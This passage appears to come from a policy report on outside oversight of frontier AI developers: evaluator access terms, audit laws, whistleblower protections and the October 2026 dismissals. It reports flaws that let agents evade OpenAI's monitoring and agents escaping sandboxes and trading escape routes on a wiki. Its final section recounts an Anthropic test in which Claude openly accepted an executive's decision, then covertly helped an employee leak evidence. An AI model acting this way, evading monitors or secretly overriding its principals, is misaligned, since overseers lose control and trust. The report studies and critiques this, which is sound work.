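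Representative Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI that he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope" of the review. His concern looks better founded now. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the breach one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That number is an allegation, but it concerns whether the breach was part of a wider pattern, which the reviewers had agreed not to examine. In a lawsuit, a court can order OpenAI to produce documents that an invited reviewer can only request.

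David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR keep their access only as long as OpenAI allows it, so they have to stay on good terms with the company. METR took no payment, in line with its standing policy, but it did accept free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth roughly $400,000. Refusing a fee removes one means of influence, but METR still depends on OpenAI for future access.

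The reviewers partly concede Krueger's point in a footnote. They knew their report might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. They still stand by their conclusions, and they praise OpenAI for answering questions and sharing data during a busy period.

The agreement let the reviewers say publicly what they had and had not seen. This did a lot to protect the review's value, because when they noted that the transcripts were incomplete, OpenAI had a reason to supply the rest.

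### Other terms for the same reviewers

METR has worked at OpenAI under stricter conditions. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post before it was published.

Between July 21 and August 11, METR and Redwood also tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions unmonitored, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary in October. OpenAI had the right to redact the summary, and this time the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified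 the fixes.

The two August reviews overlapped, and the same two nonprofits supplied the researchers for both. Only readers of the first could learn where OpenAI had removed something important. The public learns little from hearing that a review is "independent" unless its terms are disclosed too.

### From the September pledges to the October dispute

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer, with access to its internal systems and staff. On September 12 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to such evaluators and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman replied that OpenAI would do the same and promised evaluators "employee-like access". Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

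The evaluators then set out what they thought those words required. On September 18 more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for five things:

- Evaluators should be independent and keep full editorial control. A developer should not own them, do other significant business with them or make their pay depend on what they find.
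- Each developer should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and to speak to the company's board without a filter. Any redaction should have a time limit and protect only critical interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
- Developers should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and funding should continue when findings are bad.
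- Evaluators should have the access of highly privileged employees, including candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff.

The third condition allows a company to protect trade secrets, so the dispute is over who decides what counts as one and how long it stays protected. On September 22 OpenAI published its own list of four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles to follow. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle gives the developer time to fix findings before publication. That delay makes sense for a security hole, but waiting a month does not make it safer to publish a finding that managers ignored a warning.

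The voluntary White House Accord of September 29 included independent evaluation among its four safety measures but did not say how it should work, so developers and evaluators had to settle that in private contracts. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on October 13 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two unnamed people said both companies were still asking for strict editorial control on October 5. By October 8, according to one of Reuters' sources, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

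The companies worried most that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the embedded teams, and barring an evaluator from working at two developers at once. Another source, who knew of past dealings with the developers, pointed out that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be what an outsider needs to judge the risk. The missing details of how OpenAI trained the main model in the Hugging Face breach are an example.

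Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that the description didn't fit all its discussions. It said that in current talks with evaluators it had worked with before, the evaluators controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published. But it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve full reports. It would redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

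In September, Anthropic had announced that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, with the terms of access and reporting still to be settled. If Anthropic counts Faculty as new, its exception could let it approve the first embedded report on its own systems. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. But Accenture also sells services built on Anthropic's models, and in December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group, with about 30,000 Accenture staff to be trained on Claude. These ties seem hard to reconcile with the Forum's condition on other business.

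### What OpenAI agreed to in November

On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a different task.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, has the broadest outside review arrangement. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI looking for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own controls or those of its successors. They will ask whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

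METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI says METR can set its own priorities within that run, but Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes a footnote describing the scope as "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) METR and OpenAI also have a preliminary agreement on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

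In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says it will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception. Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's work, though Goodfire will publish some findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that this looks like contract work. Such work can make models safer, but a report written mainly for the company does little to help outside overseers.

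Sydney Von Arx, who helped to uncover the German wiki, told reporters that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Staff discuss on Slack what they leave out of formal reports, so reading those messages could reveal concealment that test results can't. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups over time.

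Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and rates the four groups highly, but concludes that the access falls short of Altman's promise. He also notes that OpenAI's announcement cites its commitments under the White House Accord but leaves out Altman's September 12 pledge. The accord is easier to satisfy because it doesn't specify what access an evaluator should have.

### When OpenAI will not confirm what its staff said

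Of the four agreements, Apollo's is described in the most detail. Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and one on evaluations, internal use and detectability, each with its methods, conclusions and limits. Apollo writes the conclusions, but OpenAI has a say over the supporting material.

OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI also chooses the list of employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest others. If an employee who isn't on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

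OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the redaction affects its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them. To publish anything it learns in conversation with employees, Apollo needs either independent evidence or a formal attestation from OpenAI confirming it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions.

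Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week in September. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can report it, subject to redaction. Without the logs, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to attest to the gap, and can publish what the engineer said only if OpenAI confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo could still write that OpenAI declined to attest to something relevant to monitoring, and that this weakens Apollo's conclusion about detectability.

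There is a decent case for this rule, because an engineer may be mistaken or may have heard the story second-hand, and an attestation makes the company answerable for the claim. But the rule also lets OpenAI keep a true and damaging fact out of the report by not attesting to it. Readers could treat a refusal as bad news, as Grossman's buyers did, if Apollo tells them how many attestations it asked for, how many OpenAI refused and on what subjects. They can't make that inference if the report mentions only "some limitations".

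OpenAI also learns from the request what somebody said to the evaluators. If the list of approved staff is short, the company may easily work out who said it. An engineer who realises this may speak cautiously or say only what the company has already admitted.

Apollo's right to describe the limits of its review may already have been useful. On December 4 its head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). That would be much narrower than the four questions Apollo announced. This account comes from one short news report, which includes no reply from OpenAI to the complaint.

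| | September pledges | The Forum's conditions | OpenAI's November terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | "Employee-like" (Altman) | Equal to that of highly privileged employees | Selected resources for agreed tasks; Transluce said its access was not comparable to "employee-like" |
| Scope | Not specified | Systems, serious incidents and company practices | Apollo: four claims about subversion; METR: one training run; Transluce: internal alignment tests; Goodfire: monitoring and debugging of training |
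| Conversations with staff | Not specified | Candid and one-to-one | Apollo and Transluce: people OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | No "editorial control" by the company (Amodei); "editorial independence" (OpenAI) | Full editorial control, with narrow and time-limited redactions | Apollo: its own conclusions, but OpenAI can have confidential evidence redacted, and staff statements need attestation or independent proof |

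OpenAI's terms are closest to the pledges in how they treat conclusions, since the company may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. The largest gap is on access. Anthropic's terms can't be compared with the pledges yet, because the terms for Faculty were not settled when Anthropic announced its choice.

### Audits required by law

All of these reviews depend on an invitation from the developer, which can decline to issue another. Legislators can remove that choice by requiring audits. Illinois now requires outside audits under SB 315, and California has new auditing laws. At the federal level, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act is still a proposal. Goyal and colleagues note that proposed federal legislation includes audit requirements for frontier developers.

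California's SB 1047 would have required a yearly outside audit, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Legislators dropped a similar requirement from SB 53 before they passed it.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 took different approaches to outside review. In its original form, AB 1405 provided for auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also take complaints about their conduct. The original SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. That protection would have given developers a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Legislators later amended both bills, so the final duties may differ.

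A law that requires an independent audit can also leave companies to judge whether it applies to them. Since 2023 New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and publish a summary. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. A frontier developer could use the same kind of discretion if an audit law let it decide which internal models are covered.

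### What financial auditing shows

Companies have hired and paid their own financial auditors for more than a century. The arrangement failed at Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million for the previous year's audit and $27 million for other work, such as consulting. Arthur Andersen risked losing both sources of income if it objected to Enron's accounts.

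Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Listed companies still pay their auditors, but a committee of independent directors, not the executives, now hires the auditor and sets the fee. Auditors may not sell most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and a public body inspects their work. If a company dismisses its auditor, it has to tell investors within four business days and describe any recent disagreements over the accounts. The former auditor then states in a letter whether that description is right. OpenAI would not have to make any such disclosure if it ended Apollo's pilot early.

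Some audits were still poor under these rules. In its 2023 inspections, the public body found that about 46% of the audits it examined lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion. It picks many audits because they look risky, so the rate across all audits is probably lower.

An experiment with pollution audits in India gives evidence on who should choose and pay outside reviewers. In the state of Gujarat, industrial plants hired and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) found that these auditors reported 7% of plants as exceeding the limit for particulate matter, when the true figure was 59%. For a random half of the 473 plants in the study, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. Auditors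 under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution. Because the researchers tested these changes together, the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed.

| Power | Hugging Face review | Audit of a listed US company | Gujarat's reformed audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the reviewer | OpenAI | Independent directors | Random draw |
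| Setting the questions | OpenAI and the reviewers; OpenAI set the dates | Auditing standards | Pollution rules |
| Paying | No fee; free use of OpenAI's models | The company | A central fund |
| Ending access | OpenAI | The company, which must then disclose any disagreements | Not the plant |
| Controlling the report | The reviewers, subject to OpenAI's redactions | The auditor | The auditor, who reports to the regulator |

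A central fund for AI audits would be cheap by the industry's standards. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderate audit costs $1 million or more, so auditing 15 developers once a year would cost at least $15 million a year. Computing could add a lot. The Hugging Face reviewers used about $67,000 worth of OpenAI's models a day, and at that rate 80 working days would cost over $5 million. Their task involved an unusual amount of data, but a fund that paid only salaries would still leave auditors relying on free credits from the developer.

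Assigning evaluators at random would be harder than arranging the money. Gujarat had many firms that could measure smoke, but few organisations can examine a frontier model from the inside. OpenAI has signed up four of them. If developers also bar evaluators from working for a rival at the same time, a few large contracts could leave a regulator with hardly anyone to assign.

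## Employees who report what their company withholds

An evaluator with excellent terms of access may still not know what to ask for. Suppose a developer's logs for one quarter contain 10,000 entries, and three of them record an agent's escape. If the evaluator draws 30 entries at random, she has about a 0.9% chance of finding at least one of the three. An engineer can save her the search by telling her to look at the night of June 12, provided that nobody has deleted the entries.

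Employees also know things that aren't in any log, such as why a manager cancelled a test or who chose a mild label. In the invented case of the auditor whose contract covered "all versions in use", any of the 300 people using the unfiltered version could have told her it existed. According to Keach Hagey, an OpenAI director learned of Microsoft's GPT-4 test from an employee in a corridor.

A secret can stay inside a company even when many employees know it, because their decisions about whether to report it aren't independent. They work for the same managers and fear the same consequences, so one visible dismissal can silence all of them, and good legal protection can encourage them all to report. If their decisions were independent and each had a 3% chance of reporting, the chance that at least one would report would be 95% with 100 employees (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰) and 14% with five. More than 100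 people at Cruise knew about the dragging, yet California's DMV says it heard of it from another agency.

### Five routes for a warning

| Route | What it can achieve | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | A quick fix by people who understand the system | The manager may want the matter dropped, and knows who raised it |
| Internal hotline | A report without a name on it | The company investigates itself, and the details may identify the sender |
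| Board | An order that executives have to follow | Directors may ask the same executives whether the report is true |
| Regulator | A demand for records, and perhaps a fine | The law may not protect the employee, and she may never hear what happened |
| Press | A warning that also reaches victims and other overseers | The company may trace and dismiss her, and readers can't check an unnamed source |

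Anonymity protects an employee less than it seems to. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders at AI companies, describes a February 2026 press report on how OpenAI looks for leakers. The company's security team reportedly gave a custom version of ChatGPT access to internal Slack messages, emails and documents, then compared news stories based on leaks with this material to see which employees had access to the information. A company may reasonably search for someone who is selling its designs, but the same search will also find someone who warned a reporter about a broken monitoring system.

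### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Unlike a confidentiality agreement, which forbids an employee to reveal certain information, a non-disparagement agreement forbids her to criticise the company, even if everything she says is true and already public. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement or risk losing their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, risking equity that AIWI puts at about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth.

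Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause. OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled anyone's vested shares and would not. It also promised to remove the clause from its exit papers and release people who had signed from their non-disparagement agreements, unless those agreements were mutual, according to Portfolio's *Visszavonta vitatott kilépési záradékát az OpenAI* (2024).

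On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have "only weak obligations" to tell governments, and none to tell civil society. Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* sets out what they asked of the companies:

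- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks;
- to create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- to support a culture of open criticism;
- not to retaliate against staff who go public after other routes have failed.

The signatories accepted that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should try the anonymous process first once one exists. OpenAI replied that employees could already use an anonymous integrity hotline, leadership office hours and question sessions with the board. It also said it had to protect its technology from disclosures that could help malicious actors.

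Some companies did change their rules. In July 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had put non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. It said it was removing them and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024. These changes let a former employee call the company reckless, but her confidentiality agreement may still stop her from disclosing facts an overseer would need, for example that the company's agents had escaped three times in one month.

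### When dangerous conduct breaks no law

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report a violation of the law. An employee who reports that her company is about to do something dangerous but legal may have no protection. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes this gap in the federal rules. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but it applies only to government employees. Federal protections for private-sector workers are tied to particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. State laws mostly protect reports of legal violations, though New York is an exception.

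Sayidali and colleagues apply this to the Hugging Face breach. Suppose an employee had foreseen that the model might break out of its test environment and told a government body. It is unclear whether any law would have stopped OpenAI from firing her, because running a badly isolated test is not obviously illegal.

Weak reporting duties therefore reduce both what companies disclose and the protection for employees who disclose it themselves. If a company has no duty to tell the government that an AI agent has escaped, the government doesn't hear about it from the company, and an employee who reports the escape can't claim to be exposing a breach of that duty. Federal trade secret law likewise shields employees who disclose trade secrets to officials in confidence only if they do so to report a suspected violation of law.

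### Protection in California, in Europe and in Congress

| | California's SB 53 | EU Whistleblower Directive, as applied to the AI Act | Proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Covers AI Act breaches since August 2, 2026 | Pending in Congress |
| Who is protected | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Staff, contractors, former staff, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies |
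| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | Actual or likely breaches, and attempts to conceal them | Security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law, and failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
| To whom | The Attorney General, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate | The company or a public authority; the public only in limited cases | The federal government, or people inside the company |

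Sayidali and colleagues fairly object that SB 53 protects safety warnings, the first kind of disclosure in the table, only when they concern catastrophes. But the law also protects an employee who reports a violation of SB 53 itself, however small, even if she is mistaken, as long as she has reasonable cause to believe it occurred.

SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company has to send monthly updates to the person who made a report and tell its officers and directors about reports every quarter, leaving out any who are accused. In court, an employee has to show that her report contributed to her dismissal. The company then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

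The California law is narrowest in its definition of a covered employee. An infrastructure engineer who happens to discover an escape may know more about it than the safety team does. But if managing such risks is not her job, she would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which requires reasonable cause to believe that the company broke a law or regulation.

The European directive covers far more people, and it includes reports about attempts to conceal a breach. Employees can go straight to a public authority without telling the company. They can safely go to the press only in narrower circumstances, for example when an authority has failed to act in time or the public faces imminent danger. But the directive works through the national laws of EU member states, so an engineer in San Francisco could send a report to the EU's AI Office, but if she were fired for it, she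 would struggle to use European law to get her job back.

Senator Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the Judiciary Committee, introduced the federal bill on May 15, 2025. Its standard comes from the law for government employees, so a danger need not be illegal or catastrophic for the employee who reports it to be protected. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the bill also bars companies from using agreements signed in advance to force disputes into private arbitration. It offers no reward for reporting, unlike the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme for people who report securities fraud.

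Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026. In late September, Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The bill was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so supporters will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass by early January. Grassley will then be in the minority, since *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won a 56–44 Senate majority. The bill has support from both parties, which gives it a reasonable chance of surviving the change in Senate control.

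### An engineer who knew about the German wiki

Suppose an engineer at OpenAI in San Francisco had realised on June 21, 2026 that the company's agents were filling a German website with notes. Suppose she had told her manager, who called it a research matter. What could she have done next without risking her job?

An employee who worked on monitoring or incident response would probably count as a covered employee under SB 53, but one who only maintained the network probably wouldn't.

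She would then have to show that a report about the wiki was one of the law's two kinds of protected disclosure. She could hardly argue that agents swapping quiz answers threatened a catastrophe. A better argument would be that the agents had deceived OpenAI's network filter, and that the company would violate SB 53 if it didn't report this as a critical safety incident within 15 days. That argument depends on the disputed deception clause. It would also have been premature on June 21, because the company would have had until July 6 to report. A cautious lawyer might have told her to wait those two weeks, during which the agents made another burst of edits.

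SB 53 would have protected an employee who wrote to the Attorney General, but not one who called Reuters or emailed the wiki's moderator, who most needed to know. The unnamed people who later told Reuters that OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks did so without that protection.

An engineer at a European office would have had a different problem in June, because the directive did not yet expressly cover breaches of the AI Act. By late August it did, and she could have told the AI Office that she suspected OpenAI of missing a deadline for reporting a serious incident. She would have needed only reasonable grounds to believe it.

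Under Grassley's bill, either engineer could have argued that agents using a public page to exchange ways out of their sandbox posed a substantial and specific danger, and that her manager had failed to respond. A company lawyer would dispute that the danger was substantial, but the engineer would then be arguing about how dangerous the agents were, which she is qualified to judge, rather than about the meaning of a clause that no court has interpreted.

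### The dismissals of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the outside review of the Hugging Face breach. Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang had helped start a campaign for "pacing", or slowing development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up.

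On September 1, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused". Within weeks, the company began investigating the source of the leak, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story republished by Hindustan Times.

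OpenAI suspected the three of giving details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside reviewers. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones, and found that some had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally and without details, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI almost a year earlier to remove her access, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported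 it immediately. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information.

OpenAI says it fired the employees for violating clear policies on sensitive information, and "not for raising safety concerns or speaking out". KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR that each had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. She also said that in Wang's case the access itself had not been the problem.

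OpenAI had reason to worry about its secrets, since police had recently arrested a man accused of bugging its meeting rooms, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. An investigator who finds disappearing messages between a suspected source and a suspected leaker can't assume they were harmless. Korbak's claim that such messages are a basic security practice in Silicon Valley is plausible, but their deletion also destroyed evidence that might have cleared him.

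In the researchers' favour, they say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. All three had also been raising concerns inconvenient for the company. Balesni had circulated a proposal that developers avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning, and he says he had OpenAI's permission to discuss it with Greenblatt.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, notes that even if OpenAI had good grounds for the firings, it might be unable to publish its evidence for legal and ethical reasons. He also recalls that in 2024 OpenAI fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document. That history makes outsiders more suspicious, but it isn't evidence about what the three researchers did.

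The dispute centres on a fact that is both a trade secret and something overseers need to know. If a new design hides more of a model's reasoning, rivals would like to know how it works, and overseers need to know that the model will be harder to monitor. A developer could tell an evaluator about the loss of visibility without describing the design, but its staff need a rule on what they may share. The three researchers asked OpenAI for such a rule in their letter to its safety leadership. Anthropic has since written one for METR, which is to have access like an employee's. Anthropic's staff should share information with METR, except in certain categories such as model architectures.

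SB 53 would probably not have protected conversations with METR or Greenblatt, because neither is a public authority or a superior. Balesni also says he discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive. The law could protect that conversation, but only if he was warning of a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law and could show that the conversation contributed to his dismissal.

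In their October 29 letter, the House Democrats asked Altman what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies. Constantin reports they wanted answers by November 13. No reply from OpenAI appears to be public, and no court or regulator is known to have ruled on the dismissals.

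The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR in November, though a narrower one than METR had proposed. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns, as the researchers had also feared. This is harder to check because, if he is right, the colleagues who could confirm it would be afraid to do so.

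### The Axios warnings of November

In November Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI considered some unreleased models too dangerous to release. The sources described tests in which the systems were difficult or sometimes impossible to control. Some thought the companies should stop training new models. IBTimes UK reported that employees also feared their leaders would put profit before safety.

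Neither company flatly denied the report in the replies IBTimes UK quotes. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

Two dozen sources are unlikely to have invented the same worry, so the report is good evidence that many insiders are alarmed. It is much weaker evidence about any particular model. An overseer could use the logs to check a claim that one model escaped in 6 of 10,000 runs, but such a claim might identify the few people who had seen the result. If sources stay vague to protect themselves, the overseer knows that she should ask questions but not what to ask about. Representative Casar said that the public should hear from these employees directly. A committee could take their testimony in private, where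 they could be specific.

### What happened in 22 earlier cases

AIWI has published a review of 22 cases in which insiders at AI and technology companies spoke up. Six involve named people, and the other 16 are anonymous disclosures to journalists between March 2025 and February 2026.

The employees named include Kokotajlo and his fellow signatories. Frances Haugen disclosed internal Facebook documents about harm from the company's products. Jack Poulson resigned from Google over a censored search engine for China, and Timnit Gebru left Google in a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models. Shane Jones warned that Microsoft's image generator produced violent and sexual pictures, and Lukasz Krupski reported safety problems at Tesla.

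According to AIWI, all six cases had some effect on the company, and Krupski's reports contributed to a recall of two million vehicles. The outcomes for the employees varied more. Three of the six founded organisations, and Jones still works at Microsoft. Krupski won two legal cases but received only about £10,000 and remains unemployed.

The claim that every case had an effect is weak evidence about an engineer's own chances of having one. AIWI found more than 70 cases and chose those that concerned AI safety or frontier developers. It worked from public sources, so it could not have included an employee who gave up after her manager ignored her. It also counts public scrutiny as an effect, and any case that reaches the news will receive some. AIWI asked the whistleblowers to comment on their case studies but did not contact the companies.

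AIWI says in its announcement that Kokotajlo's case influenced SB 53, but later in the announcement it describes the direct link to policy as unknown.

The anonymous cases are more useful for showing what insiders notice. In one, people at OpenAI said the company had cut safety evaluations of major models from months to days and had tested earlier versions than the ones it released. In another, Meta allegedly submitted a specially tuned model to a benchmark instead of the public model. An auditor who heard either claim would know which version numbers to compare. OpenAI accounts for six of the 16 cases and xAI for five, which may reflect conditions at those companies or where reporters have the best contacts.

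### When Claude helped an employee to leak

An AI agent with access to a company's messages and test files may notice a cover-up before any employee does. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) describes research Anthropic published in July 2026 on how its own model might react.

The researchers placed Claude Opus 4.5 on a fictional Anthropic safety team under the name Atlas. They gave it access to staff messages, calendars and research files, and told it, among other things, to "do the right thing, even when it's hard". They then led it to discover conflicting results in the safety evaluation of a forthcoming model. Atlas raised the matter with the team and emailed a simulated version of Dario Amodei, who replied that he had reviewed the evidence and decided to proceed.

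Atlas answered that it respected his decision, but then tried to alert outside researchers. When that failed, it gave the evidence to a junior employee called Jenny, encouraged her to leak it and helped her do so. None of this really happened at Anthropic. The company's post called the conduct "clear misaligned behaviour that should be studied further and mitigated".

Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, warned that researchers can build such scenarios to produce a particular result. He also suggested that Anthropic has an incentive to present language models as dangerous. The scenario shows that Claude can act this way, but not how often it would in a real office.

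There is a case for AI systems that report their developers. An agent can read every line of a log that no human has time to read. It has no shares or career to lose, so the pressures that keep employees quiet might not affect it. Executives would also have less reason to conceal an escape if they expected their own software to report it.

The objections are stronger, at least for now. An agent may misread the evidence, and it can repeat the same mistake across a huge number of tasks. If a company gave its agents a million tasks a day and they wrongly alleged a cover-up in one in a million, the company would face an average of one false accusation a day. Someone could also plant false documents to make an agent leak real ones.

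Atlas also misled the person it was working for by accepting his decision and then secretly working against it. An overseer who has to worry about models hiding their actions can't welcome that habit, even when the cause is good. Aengus Lynch, the lead researcher, asked who would be accountable for the leak, since nobody had told the model to leak anything or coach Jenny, and much of her motivation came from the AI. He also doubted that a system willing to override people for ethical reasons would always have ethical reasons.

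Atlas's first email to the chief executive raises none of these problems, because the executive could read, question and overrule it. A developer could keep that benefit by having an agent send any sign of a concealed incident to a named safety officer outside the release team, with a copy to the board's safety committee. People would choose the recipients in advance and decide what to do with each alert. The developer could still retrain the agent or change the recipients, so an auditor would need to stage a fake cover-up occasionally and check that the alert arrived.
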